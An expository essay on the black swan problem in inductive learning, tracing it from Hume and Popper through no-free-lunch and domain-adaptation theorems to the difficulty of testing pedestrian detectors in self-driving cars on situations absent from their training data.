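# The black swan problem in inductive learning: why data cannot settle situations a system has never met

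## What the black swan problem is

The black swan problem is a limit on inductive learning, which means deriving a general rule from particular examples. The rule also gives answers for kinds of case that were not among the examples, and nothing in the examples shows whether those answers are right. Philosophers have argued over this for centuries as the problem of induction. Engineers ran into it when they began to build machines, such as self-driving cars, whose behaviour comes from inductive learning. All machine learning from data is inductive.

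### The swans

The Roman satirist Juvenal, writing in the second century, used the black swan as a figure for extreme rarity, and his readers took it that no such bird existed. In sixteenth-century London people still used the phrase for something impossible. Every swan in the European records was white. Then in 1697 a Dutch expedition under Willem de Vlamingh found black swans living in Western Australia. (The engineers Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, who brought the story into the safety literature on self-driving cars, put the discovery in the late 1700s. The usual date is 1697, and nothing in their argument depends on it.)

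Black swans were not rare where they lived, but Europeans had never looked there, and looking harder at home would not have helped. Nielson and Elton (2021), in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, point out that even a properly random sample of swans in sixteenth-century Europe would have been 100 per cent white. A statistician of the time could have counted swans on every river from Portugal to Poland and calculated a very small margin of error, but it would have applied only to Europe. Nielson and Elton conclude that a sample supports good predictions only for someone who already has a correct theory of which variables matter. Here the variable was location, which nobody had a reason to suspect.

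### Hume and Popper

David Hume gave the classic form of the argument in 1739 and a shorter version in 1748. In his example, bread of a certain appearance has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. As Henderson reconstructs the reasoning in *The Problem of Induction*, this expectation rests on a premise that the past loaves do not supply, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle. Hume allowed for two kinds of argument that could support it. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes and the next loaf poisons us. An argument from experience would be that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, which assumes the principle in dispute.

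Hume did not object to expecting bread to nourish us because it has before. He thought we make such inferences from past to future cases by custom, or habit, and that this instinct may serve us better than reasoning would. Philosophers still disagree about whether he showed that inductive inferences have no justification or only that no chain of reasoning lies behind them. Some reply to him by giving up certainty and trying to prove that the next loaf will very probably nourish us. For machine learning, it is enough to accept a modest part of Hume's argument, that a conclusion about unseen cases needs some assumption in addition to the cases seen. Several of the replies to Hume are consistent with this part, since they defend a further principle of some kind.

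In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper wrote that however many white swans we have seen, we may not conclude that all swans are white. He thought probability didn't solve the problem either, because whoever assigns a probability to the general statement needs a new principle to justify the assignment, and then another to justify that principle. But he noticed an asymmetry. Although no collection of particular observations entails a universal statement, a single observation can contradict one, so one black swan refutes "all swans are white" by ordinary deduction.

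Someone who claims that all swans are white could still reply that the black Australian bird is not a swan. Popper admitted that logic permits such evasions, and he proposed a method for science that rules them out. In his view, surviving severe tests gives a theory provisional support, which it may lose in a later test. The same asymmetry applies to testing machines. A million detections do not prove that a car detects all pedestrians, because it could still miss one, and a single miss would refute the claim.

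Popper went further and denied that induction exists. This seems at first to conflict with machine learning, since systems trained on examples often do very well on new ones. Nielson and Elton, who side with Popper and think he solved Hume's problem, respond by distinguishing two things called induction. They agree that inferring a law about all swans from several white ones is invalid. The second, more modest kind uses a random sample to estimate how common white swans are, which gives useful rules of thumb but no certainty. They put the statistical side of machine learning in this second category. The remaining difficulty is determining which swans the sample represents.

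### Training, testing and distributions

To train a program to decide whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, its developers collect photographs and label each one. The program contains many adjustable numbers. Training changes them little by little until the program's answers match the labels as closely as possible, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

Agreement with the labels proves little, because a program could achieve it by memorising the photographs. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares two students preparing for an exam. Ellie has memorised the answers to all the old papers. Irene has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and gets 90 per cent. Ellie easily beats Irene if the exam reuses old questions, but if the questions are new, Irene may still get 90 per cent while Ellie has no memorised answers to use.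 Machine learning needs programs that, like Irene, can perform well on cases outside the training examples, which is called generalisation.

Developers measure it by setting aside a random part of their examples before training and testing the finished program on that part. This held-out test catches memorisation well, but where the examples came from limits what it can establish. Any process of collecting data turns up some situations often, some rarely and some never. The probabilities of these situations make up the training distribution, and the situations with a probability above zero are its support.

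The textbook's two definitions of error make the dependence exact. The training error is the average loss over the *n* training examples,

*R*_emp = (1/*n*) Σ *l*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)),

where *x*ᵢ is an input (a photograph), *y*ᵢ its correct label, *f*(*x*ᵢ) the program's answer and *l* a number for how bad the answer is. The generalisation error is the average loss over everything the source of the data might produce,

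*R* = E[*l*(*x*, *y*, *f*(*x*))], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*.

*R* is an average over *P*, the training distribution, so a situation to which *P* gives probability zero adds nothing to *R*, however badly the program would handle it. The held-out test estimates *R*, so it doesn't account for such situations either. Similarly, a naturalist who sets aside a tenth of his European swans to check the rule that all swans are white will find the rule correct every time.

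Developers therefore assume that the cases met in use come from the same distribution as the training examples, each drawn independently of the others. Without some such assumption, *Dive into Deep Learning* remarks, "we would be dead in the water". The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the name "inductive learning hypothesis" to the field's working belief that a rule which does well on a large enough set of training examples will also do well on examples nobody has observed. This usually holds for new cases from the same source. It failed for the swans of Western Australia because they came from a different source, so observing more European swans would not have helped.

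### Koopman and Wagner's version

Koopman and Wagner came to the problem from testing safety-critical software. Car makers follow a standard, ISO 26262, that lays out development as a V, with specifications and designs down one arm and tests up the other. Each type of test corresponds to a particular document on the opposite arm. Koopman and Wagner consider inductive learning one of five features of self-driving cars that make this scheme hard to apply. A learned component has no document that states what it should recognise, so the training set acts as its requirements.

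It follows that a situation missing from the training set is missing from the requirements as well, and a tester who checks the one against the other finds nothing wrong. Koopman and Wagner call this the black swan problem. If the system has not seen a special case, they argue, it cannot learn that case, and the people who review the system may be unable to imagine the bias that results. (Reviewers could look inside for the bias if they were able to read off which rule the system had learned, but with most learned systems they can't.)

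Their example is a pedestrian detector whose training data contain few or no wheelchair users. If there are none, many different rules can separate the pedestrians in the photographs from everything else. A rule could be based on a face above a torso, an upright shape of roughly human height, or a pair of moving legs. These three rules give the same answer for people who walk, so the labels do not determine which one the detector learns. The rules give different answers for a person sitting in a wheelchair, who has a face and a torso but is lower than someone walking and does not swing their legs. Whether the car detects that person depends on which rule the training process happened to produce. The developers did not choose the rule, and they could not have discovered from the held-out photographs, which also lack wheelchairs, that more than one rule was possible.

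Having a few wheelchair users in the data helps less than one might hope. If 20 of 100,000 pedestrian photographs show somebody in a wheelchair, a detector that misses all 20 loses 0.02 percentage points of accuracy, which no one will notice in the overall score. A random test set of 10,000 of those photographs would include about two wheelchairs on average. A reviewer who thinks of wheelchairs can test for them specifically, and any competent reviewer now will because the example is famous, but no one can do this for a situation that no one has thought of yet.

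Clothing is a less obvious case. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* describes a car that learns to avoid pedestrians from people in orange safety shirts. The car may learn to recognize hands, arms and legs, or just orange shirts. Koopman reports nearly the reverse from practice in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones, where people wear yellow.

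### Three kinds of unseen situation

Engineers tend to use "edge case" for any situation missing from a system's data, though Koopman's examples show that these situations are missing for different reasons and need different fixes.

Some situations are missing from the training data because nobody collected data where they occur. Koopman describes a system trained on dry days and wet days, whose examples form two clusters on a chart. A damp road, with the rain over and no puddles left, falls between the clusters, and the system may treat it arbitrarily as entirely dry or entirely wet. A frozen road lies far from both clusters, and the system has nothing to extrapolate from. These are coverage gaps, meaning situations that occur in use but had little or no chance of entering the training data. Another thousand hours of driving in the same sun and rain would not close them, so someone has to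 collect data in the missing conditions, such as frost. An input that the training distribution would never or almost never produce is called out-of-distribution, and Koopman applies the term to both the damp road and the frozen one.

A tail event, by contrast, belongs to the training distribution but is so rare that a given sample probably lacks it. Koopman illustrates this with the American lottery Powerball, where the chance of winning the grand prize is 1 in 292,201,338. Even a fair sample of a million tickets has only about one chance in 300 of containing a jackpot, the most important outcome. On the road, tail events include an oil spill that makes dry pavement slippery and a severe crash, which Koopman compares to winning the lottery in reverse. More data of the same kind eventually helps with tail events, though it may take an enormous amount.

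The hardest kind of new situation to spot is a combination of things that each appeared in training but never together. Any decent training set for a self-driving car contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. Suppose a person is standing next to a stop sign with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Koopman adds the example of a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. An inventory of the objects in the training data would not reveal these gaps, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A hundred kinds of object already make 161,700 different groups of three.

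The categories overlap, because a given combination is also a coverage gap if it is impossible under the training distribution, or a tail event if it is only very improbable. None of the categories depends on what people find unusual. Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is in life, so a heavy parka is an edge case if the cameras recorded only in summer.

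### Taleb's black swan

Most readers will know the phrase from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Taleb defines a black swan as an event with three attributes: it lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to it; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the First World War and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

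In machine learning, the black swan problem does not require the extreme impact or the explanation in hindsight that Taleb's definition includes. A detector that overlooks a wheelchair user on an empty pavement has the problem even if no harm results. The event does not have to surprise people either, since wheelchairs are an everyday sight and only the training set lacks them. Both ideas are relative to an observer. Taleb remarks that the turkey's black swan is no surprise to the butcher, and one car's coverage gap may likewise be routine for a car trained in another city. Safety assessors have also used the term in the narrower sense. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, bring up the "Black Swan problem" when they ask whether training data represent the environment in which a system will operate. By that standard, the black swans seen in 1697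 were a coverage gap with little impact.

### Two readings of "it cannot learn that case"

Koopman and Wagner's claim that a system cannot learn a case it has not seen can mean two things, and many arguments about the safety of learned systems shift between them. The strong reading is that the system must fail when it meets such a case, while the weak reading is that the training data do not determine the right response. On the weak reading, a correct response comes from something besides the data, such as the learner's bias toward some of the rules that fit the data, or from luck.

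The examples above support only the weak reading. A detector that learned to rely on faces and torsos will find the wheelchair user although it never saw one in training. A car that classifies a damp road as wet slows down and comes to no harm, while one that classifies it as dry may skid, even though both learned from the same data. *Dive into Deep Learning* states that once the distribution shifts, nothing follows about generalisation without a further assumption. So neither a good result nor a bad one is guaranteed. An introductory machine-learning text from Princeton sounds stricter when it calls a model's predictions valid only for data from the distribution on which the model was fitted. But a prediction that is no longer justified can still come true, as the prediction that Hume's next loaf will nourish very likely will.

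Koopman sometimes comes close to the strong reading. He writes that, equipment defects aside, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has by definition met something on which it was under-trained. This follows from how he defines edge cases, and it does not imply that a car will fail whenever it meets something on which it was under-trained. The weak reading is a matter of logic, and mathematicians have proved versions of it. Whether the strong reading holds for a particular system depends on which rule the system has learned, and finding that out requires testing it on the unfamiliar case.

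## Why observed cases do not settle unseen ones

### Eight situations and 256 rules

Suppose a simplified version of the pedestrian detector describes every object in front of the car by three yes/no features: whether it shows a face above a torso, whether it is about as tall as a standing adult, and whether it has moving legs. Three yes/no features make 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns "pedestrian" or "not a pedestrian" to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The developers have photographs of objects matching five of the eight inputs, and they label those five.

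| Object | Face above torso | Adult height | Moving legs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litter bin | no | no | no | not a pedestrian |
| Dog | no | no | yes | not a pedestrian |
| Parking meter | no | yes | no | not a pedestrian |
| Person standing still | yes | yes | no | pedestrian |
| Person walking towards the car | yes | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| Person walking away from the car | no | yes | yes | (no photograph) |
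| Wheelchair user | yes | no | no | (no photograph) |
| Small child running | yes | no | yes | (no photograph) |

Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five labels reduce the count from 256 to 8. The eight remaining rules give the same answers for the five photographed objects, but together they cover every possible combination of answers for the other three. Four of them classify the wheelchair user as a pedestrian and four do not, and the split is the same for the child and for the person walking away. One of the eight is "anything with a face above a torso", which includes the wheelchair user. Another is "anything with a face above a torso and adult height", which does not. Another million photographs of standing adults, dogs and litter bins would eliminate neither rule, because both classify all of those correctly.

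Whatever the detector answers on the three missing rows, it makes no mistakes under one of the eight possible sets of correct answers, one mistake under three of them, two under three more, and three under the last. That averages 1.5 mistakes in three, the same as guessing. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) contains a similar table, in which the task is to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal is tasty from its temperature, colour and smell. Six of the eight bowls are labelled, which leaves four possible rules, and every way of guessing the last two labels does equally well on average across those rules.

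Adding more features doesn't help. Twenty yes-or-no features allow 1,048,576 different inputs, so a developer who labelled a million of them would still have 48,576 unlabelled. For each of those, exactly half of the rules that fit the labelled inputs would output yes.

Any reader of the table knows from a lifetime among people that the three missing rows are all pedestrians, but the five labels contain none of that knowledge.

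### Wolpert's theorem

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert turned this counting argument into a general result, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, measured what he called off-training-set error, which is the chance of a wrong answer on a case that is not among the training examples. He then averaged this error over all possible true rules and gave every one of them the same weight. For yes/no labels, where each mistake costs 1 and each correct answer costs 0, the result is

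E[*L*_off(*A*(*S*))] = 1/2.

Here *S* is a training sample that omits at least one possible input, *A*(*S*) is the rule that the learning algorithm *A* produces from *S*, and *L*_off is the off-training-set error of that rule. The average is one half for any algorithm *A*.

Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, a standard method for choosing among learning algorithms by testing each on held-out parts of the data and keeping the best. Anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. Wolpert showed that, loosely speaking, there are as many true rules for which anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation as rules for which it does worse. He also showed that a low error on a large training set, combined with a restricted class of rules, does not justify concluding that error on cases outside the training set is probably low. The usual guarantees of learning theory still hold because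 they count errors over all cases from the source, including repeats of cases already seen.

The result depends on how one counts mistakes. Suppose the detector reports a probability, and the penalty is the square of its distance from the truth. The penalty for answering 50 per cent is always 0.25, while the penalty for a confident answer is either 0 or 1 and averages 0.5 when there is nothing to learn. The uncertain answer therefore does better on average, and Wolpert acknowledged that algorithms do differ under such measures.

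Most critics have objected to the averaging. Giving every rule the same weight amounts to tossing a coin for the label of each input, so that a million labels carry no information about the next one. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", and all algorithms unsurprisingly do equally badly there. Wolpert answered that unequal weights could help or hurt a given algorithm, and that its user has to show which. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has just as much need to justify his equal weights, and has not done so. They seem right, since nobody has explained what it would mean for the rules of the universe to be chosen at random.

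A weaker statement holds without any averaging. For every algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an exact version from the textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. If the sample covers no more than half of the possible inputs, then for every learner there is a true rule on which its expected error is at least a quarter, although some other learner makes no errors on that rule. The quarter comes from guessing wrong half the time on the unseen half of the inputs. Because this version counts error over all inputs, including those in the sample, objections to Wolpert's unusual measure of error don't apply to it.

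### Inductive bias

A learner that picks one of the eight surviving rules must have some reason besides the photographs. Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias cannot generalise. By bias he meant any basis, other than agreement with the training examples, for preferring one rule to another. This is now called inductive bias, and it is not a defect. Without it, the detector could not classify the wheelchair user, because the eight rules split four against four.

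Suppose the detector chooses the surviving rule that mentions the fewest features. That rule is "a face above a torso", the only one of the eight that mentions a single feature, since "adult height" alone would include the parking meter and "moving legs" alone would include the dog. With this bias, the detector finds the wheelchair user and the child but misses the person walking away. A detector with a cautious bias, which treats an object as a pedestrian if it fits any surviving rule, finds all three. But on a street with posters of faces instead of wheelchair users, the same caution would make the car brake for the posters. Neither bias came from the photographs, and which one works better depends on the street.

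Wolpert points out in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a rule to a training set and then uses it in the real world implicitly makes an assumption about the physical universe. Preferring short rules is one such assumption, and it has been rather successful, though it is less definite than it looks.

### Goodman's "grue"

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why observed cases do not settle unseen ones with what he called the new riddle of induction. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (Deng and Varzi, 2019) explains the riddle for a machine-learning audience. Every emerald observed up to some time *t* has been green. An object is "grue" if it is green when observed before *t* and blue afterwards, so every emerald observed so far has also been grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are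 grue" fit the evidence equally well, but the first leads us to expect a green emerald after *t* and the second a blue one.

Goodman pointed out that whether "grue" seems a contrived word with a date hidden in it depends on the vocabulary one starts with. For someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before *t*, green afterwards), "green" is the contrived word, since it means grue before *t* and bleen afterwards.

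The same thing can happen to the detector. Suppose its sensors reported three other yes/no features: whether the object shows at least two of the three signs of a pedestrian, whether the first and second signs agree (both present or both absent), and whether the second and third agree. These features carry the same information, since the original three can be worked out from them for each of the eight inputs. But "at least two of the three signs" is now a single feature, and it is the only single feature that fits all five photographs. "A face above a torso" is now a clumsy rule with an exception. A detector with the same preference for few features would therefore choose a different rule after training on the same five photographs. It would detect the child and the person walking away but miss the wheelchair user.

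According to Deng and Varzi, learning theory deals with Goodman's riddle by assuming Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits one's experience. They doubt that this always gives a sensible rule. Their best example is a program whose makers said it could recognise criminals from portraits. Critics found that it sorted the portraits by whether the person frowned. "Criminal" and "frowning" coincided in the data much as "green" and "grue" do, and the frown was easier to pick up.

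### When the environment changes

The examples so far treat every unseen input as equally important, but a developer usually cares about how often unseen situations will turn up in use. Another version of the argument takes this frequency into account, and it uses only two rules instead of averaging over all of them.

Let *U* be the set of situations outside the support of the training distribution, and let *q* be the share of future cases that fall in *U*. Take one way of labelling all situations, *f*₁. Make a second, *f*₂, that agrees with *f*₁ everywhere outside *U* and gives the opposite answer everywhere inside it. The training data never include a case from *U*, so they look exactly the same whether *f*₁ or *f*₂ is true. A learner trained on them therefore produces the same detector *h* in both worlds. On any case in *U*, *h* has to answer yes or no, and its answer is wrong under exactly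 one of the two labellings. Adding up the errors gives

err₁(*h*) + err₂(*h*) ≥ *q*,

and so at least one of the two errors is *q*/2 or more.

If a fleet of cars meets a million objects a day and 0.2 per cent of them are of kinds that the training process could not have produced, the detector misjudges at least 1,000 of those 2,000 objects under one of the two labellings. Enlarging the training set does not change this bound, because the set's size does not appear in the derivation. Unlabelled photographs from the new environment don't help either, because they would look the same under both labellings. Tossing a coin for every case in *U* gives an expected error of *q*/2 on those cases under any labelling, and no learner can guarantee a lower one. A fixed detector's error on them can reach *q* if the true labelling contradicts it everywhere in *U*.

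*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result "support mismatch impossibility". "Impossibility" here means that the training data alone cannot guarantee the right labelling. The detector may still well be right about which of the two labellings is true.

### Ben-David's impossibility theorems

Researchers call the task of learning in one environment and performing in another domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions about the two environments are enough to guarantee success. Their learner gets labelled examples from the training environment and unlabelled ones from the new environment. They examined three assumptions:

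- The two environments produce similar inputs.
- Some single rule, in the class of rules the learner considers, has a low error in both.
- The correct label for any given input is the same in both, which researchers call covariate shift.

The third assumption, covariate shift, is a popular one. Under it, the correct label for a given input is the same in both settings, so a wheelchair user counts as a pedestrian in Oslo as well as in Phoenix. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift does not guarantee success, even when combined with either one of the other two assumptions.

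Their first example is a street with odd house numbers on one side and even numbers on the other. The learner trains on the odd side, where no house has flooded, and is then used on the even side, where every house has. Covariate shift holds because no house has two labels. The two sets of house numbers are also very similar, because any stretch of the street contains nearly as many odd numbers as even ones. Suppose the learner considers only rules of the form "every house below number *t* has flooded". Some rule of this form is perfect for each side taken separately. But any rule that fits the odd side must classify nearly every house on the street as dry, so it is right about at most one house on the even side. The example violates the second assumption, that a single rule works on both sides.

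Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing points on the even side a tiny probability in the training environment does not change the outcome. The new situations are then formally inside the support, but a realistic sample still contains none of them. A tail event can therefore cause the same trouble as a complete coverage gap.

They also tested a common remedy, giving extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new environment. They constructed pairs of tasks that no learner can distinguish using its training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and ruins it in the other. Another remedy is to train a network so that its internal representations of the two environments look alike. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) contains a small example in which a network meets that objective perfectly but its error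 in the new environment is still arbitrarily bad. This could happen to the pedestrian detector. A wheelchair user and a litter bin are both low objects without moving legs, so a network could make the new street resemble the old one by representing the wheelchair user as a litter bin.

### Assumptions that restore learning

If the first two assumptions hold together, there is a guarantee. Write err_old(*h*) and err_new(*h*) for the error of a rule *h* in the two environments. For any two rules in the learner's class, look at how often they disagree in each environment, and let *d* be the largest difference between those two frequencies. Let *h*\* be the rule with the smallest combined error across both environments, and call that combined error λ. Then

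err_new(*h*) ≤ err_old(*h*) + *d* + λ.

The proof has three steps. In the new environment, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement is at most *d* larger than in the old environment. In the old environment, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these quantities gives the right-hand side.

For the pedestrian detector, the rules "a face above a torso" and "a face above a torso and adult height" agree on every training photograph. On a street where wheelchair users and small children make up 2 per cent of objects, they disagree 2 per cent of the time, so *d* is at least 0.02 and the guarantee allows that much extra error. If the developers could justify dropping one of the rules from the class beforehand, *d* could shrink. They can estimate *d* from unlabelled photographs of the new street, but λ depends on labels for those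 photographs, which they do not have. Anyone who relies on the guarantee is therefore assuming that λ is small.

Covariate shift can still help if the training distribution also covers every situation that will occur in use, and covers each reasonably often. A large enough sample then eventually contains the answer for every situation, but that sample may have to be very large. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, assumed that the environments were closely related and that a small class of rules contained a perfect one. They found that the number of examples needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the new environment, which are easy to collect. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that their case is extreme, because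 the learner knows so much in advance that a single labelled example from the new environment would be enough to find the perfect rule.

One label from the right place can therefore be worth more than any number from the wrong one. The *q*/2 argument has the same feature, since a single labelled case from *U* shows which of *f*₁ and *f*₂ is false. (Other pairs of labellings remain, and the developer has to know that *U* exists in order to collect the label.)

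### The reply that real problems are not random

Machine learning works very well on many real problems, so any argument that implies such success is extremely unlikely must be flawed. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) attribute this success to the kind of data the world produces. They measure data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million ones has a short program, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the string itself. At most one string in 512 of any given length has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

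The coin tosses correspond to the typical case in Wolpert's average. Goldblum and colleagues proved their own no-free-lunch theorem for this case, showing that if the labels in a large dataset are random, then with high probability no program of limited size predicts them appreciably better than chance. They then used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets. The labels shrank so much that the researchers could reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that they were random. Networks designed for photographs even did well on tables about airline delays, which the researchers had rearranged into image format. A preference for simple rules apparently suits a wide range of real problems.

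This refutes the claim that all learning algorithms are equivalent in practice. It is a much weaker objection to the *q*/2 argument, because both labellings there can be simple. If *f*₁ has a short program and *U* has a short description, then *f*₂ also has a short program, which computes *f*₁ and reverses the answer inside *U*. For example, "all people on the street" is simple, and "all people on the street except those in wheelchairs" is only a few words longer. A preference for simplicity favours the first, which happens to be correct. It would also favour "all swans are white" over "all swans are white except in Australia", even though Australia has black swans. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish whether a learner can solve a problem from how a model handles out-of-distribution inputs, and their results concern the former.

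Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that a method using data alone must have a bias that somebody could challenge, but they argue that most standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model. The model is the set of rules the user is prepared to consider, or the weights on those rules. A method that takes both inputs can be justified relative to its model, because given enough data from the same source, it does nearly as well as the best rule in whatever class the user supplies. On this view, cross-validation has a justification that anti-cross-validation lacks. But according to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), no model, including one that prefers simple rules, has an absolute justification that would hold in every situation.

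Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical error. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A pedestrian detector might rely on the assumption that pedestrians have faces above their torsos, and a person can examine that without deciding whether nature as a whole is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that a sceptic can still ask what justifies each local assumption, and then what justifies the answer. Focusing on local assumptions still helps an engineer, provided that somebody can state them, which is often difficult with a trained network.

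### Solomonoff's bound

In the 1960s and 1970s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed a method of prediction that seems to need almost no local assumptions. It predicts each next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones. Every program that could be producing the sequence gets a starting weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. The method drops each program that gets a symbol wrong and predicts the symbol to which the remaining programs give the most total weight.

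If a program of *K* bits is producing the sequence, the predictor makes at most *K* mistakes in total. The weights start with a sum of no more than 1. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because at least that much was on the wrong symbol. The true program never gets a symbol wrong, so its weight of 2^(−*K*) always remains. The total therefore can't fall below 2^(−*K*), and it can be halved at most *K* times before reaching that limit. This is the same halving as in the table of 256 rules, with unequal weights.

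Solomonoff's general result also covers sequences with some randomness in them. If *μ*ₜ is the true probability that the next symbol is a one, and *M*ₜ is the probability that the predictor gives it, then

Σₜ E[(*M*ₜ − *μ*ₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · *K*(*μ*),

where *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The sum runs over all time and is still finite, so the predictions become correct in the long run. This is a remarkable theorem. It does not require the future to come from the same distribution as the past, and a change of environment does no harm to the bound as long as some program describes the whole history, change included.

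But the bound limits only the total number of mistakes, not when they happen. A sequence of a trillion ones followed by zeros for ever has a program only slightly longer than the program for "ones for ever", because "a trillion" is a short description, so the limit on mistakes is low. Yet after a trillion ones, the predictor is almost certain that the next symbol is a one, and it is wrong. The theorem allows this as one of the *K* mistakes. Goodman's emeralds behave the same way if they turn blue at *t*.

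The bound also does not distinguish minor mistakes from serious ones. If the shortest program for a car's surroundings had a thousand bits, the theorem would allow a thousand mistakes, which could all be misread billboards or all be collisions. A realistic program for a city would be far longer. Multiplying the bound by the harm of the worst mistake gives a limit on total harm, but that limit is useless when the worst mistake is a death. The theorem also assumes that the predictor receives the correct symbol after every guess, whereas a car that drives past someone it failed to detect may never receive that correction.

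The method is also impossible to carry out exactly, because no computer can compute the full collection of programs and their outputs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, just as the simplest rule for the detector depended on the choice of features. Changing the language alters every *K* by at most a constant, which makes no difference to an infinite sequence but may matter a great deal for the next prediction. Nielson and Elton consider the method unfit as a foundation for AI mainly because of its starting weights. One of the problems they call fatal is that the predictor can learn the true process only if it gave that process some weight to begin with (the "grain of truth" problem). Solomonoff's weights cover every computable process, so his theorem assumes that the world is computable, which is a far weaker assumption than most.

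### Do explanations reach further?

Followers of Popper reject the premise of this discussion. They argue that science uses explanations, which are not summaries of data, to predict things nobody has ever observed. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) gives the death of the sun as an example. The sun has risen on every day in the record, and a method that extended the record would predict that it always will. Astronomers expect it to die in some billions of years because they have a theory of how stars work. Similarly, general relativity led physicists to expect black holes before anyone had observed one.

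Habaraduwa adopts the physicist David Deutsch's view that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change its parts without spoiling its account of the facts. The Greek myth that explains winter by a marriage contract between Hades and the daughter of the goddess Demeter is easy to vary, since any other god and contract would explain winter equally well. Deutsch uses the term "reach" for an explanation's ability to apply outside the cases that prompted it. Habaraduwa concludes that explanations can extrapolate from one distribution to another, while inductive models, including all neural networks trained on labelled examples, cannot.

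The contrast is partly right. A statistician with a thousand white swans from Europe has no reason to treat Australia differently. A naturalist who thinks that plumage colour is inherited, and that populations separated by an ocean can come to differ, would hesitate to predict the colour of Australian swans. Under the naturalist's theory, location is a variable that matters, which is what Nielson and Elton found missing from the European sample.

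Still, the *q*/2 argument applies to explanations too, because it doesn't depend on where the yes/no answers come from. For any theory that fits the evidence so far, there is a rival that fits the same evidence but differs on unseen cases, so we cannot choose between them on the evidence alone. A Popperian would reject the rival as an arbitrary patch that is easy to vary. That is good advice, but a preference for theories that are hard to vary is what Mitchell meant by a bias, a ground for choosing among rules that fit the data equally well. It works only if such theories do tend to hold in new situations.

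A theory that explains the observed cases well usually holds in unseen ones, but not always. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and observers found Neptune close to that place. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet inside it, which others named Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it does not exist. The irregularity arises because Newton's theory is slightly wrong close to the sun, as Einstein's theory later showed. Almost nothing in Newton's theory can be changed without spoiling its explanations, and Le Verrier's reasoning was the same in both cases. Only observation could show that it worked for Uranus and not for Mercury.

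The line between explanations and inductive models is also less sharp than Habaraduwa makes it. His example of prediction without explanation is Carl Friedrich Gauss's prediction of where the asteroid Ceres would reappear. The astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi had observed Ceres 22 times in 1801 before losing it in the sun's glare, and Gauss fitted an orbit with six adjustable numbers to those observations. But Gauss took the form of the orbit from Kepler's laws. A flexible curve with no astronomy in it could have passed through the same 22 points and then predicted the wrong position. The fitting was inductive, but it worked beyond the data because a theory supplied the inductive bias. A neural network whose designers build in some physics is in a similar position.

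To support the claim that inductive models cannot extrapolate, Habaraduwa cites systems that broke down after slight changes to medical images or to a computer game. These cases show that such models can fail outside their training distribution, but they do not show that failure is inevitable.

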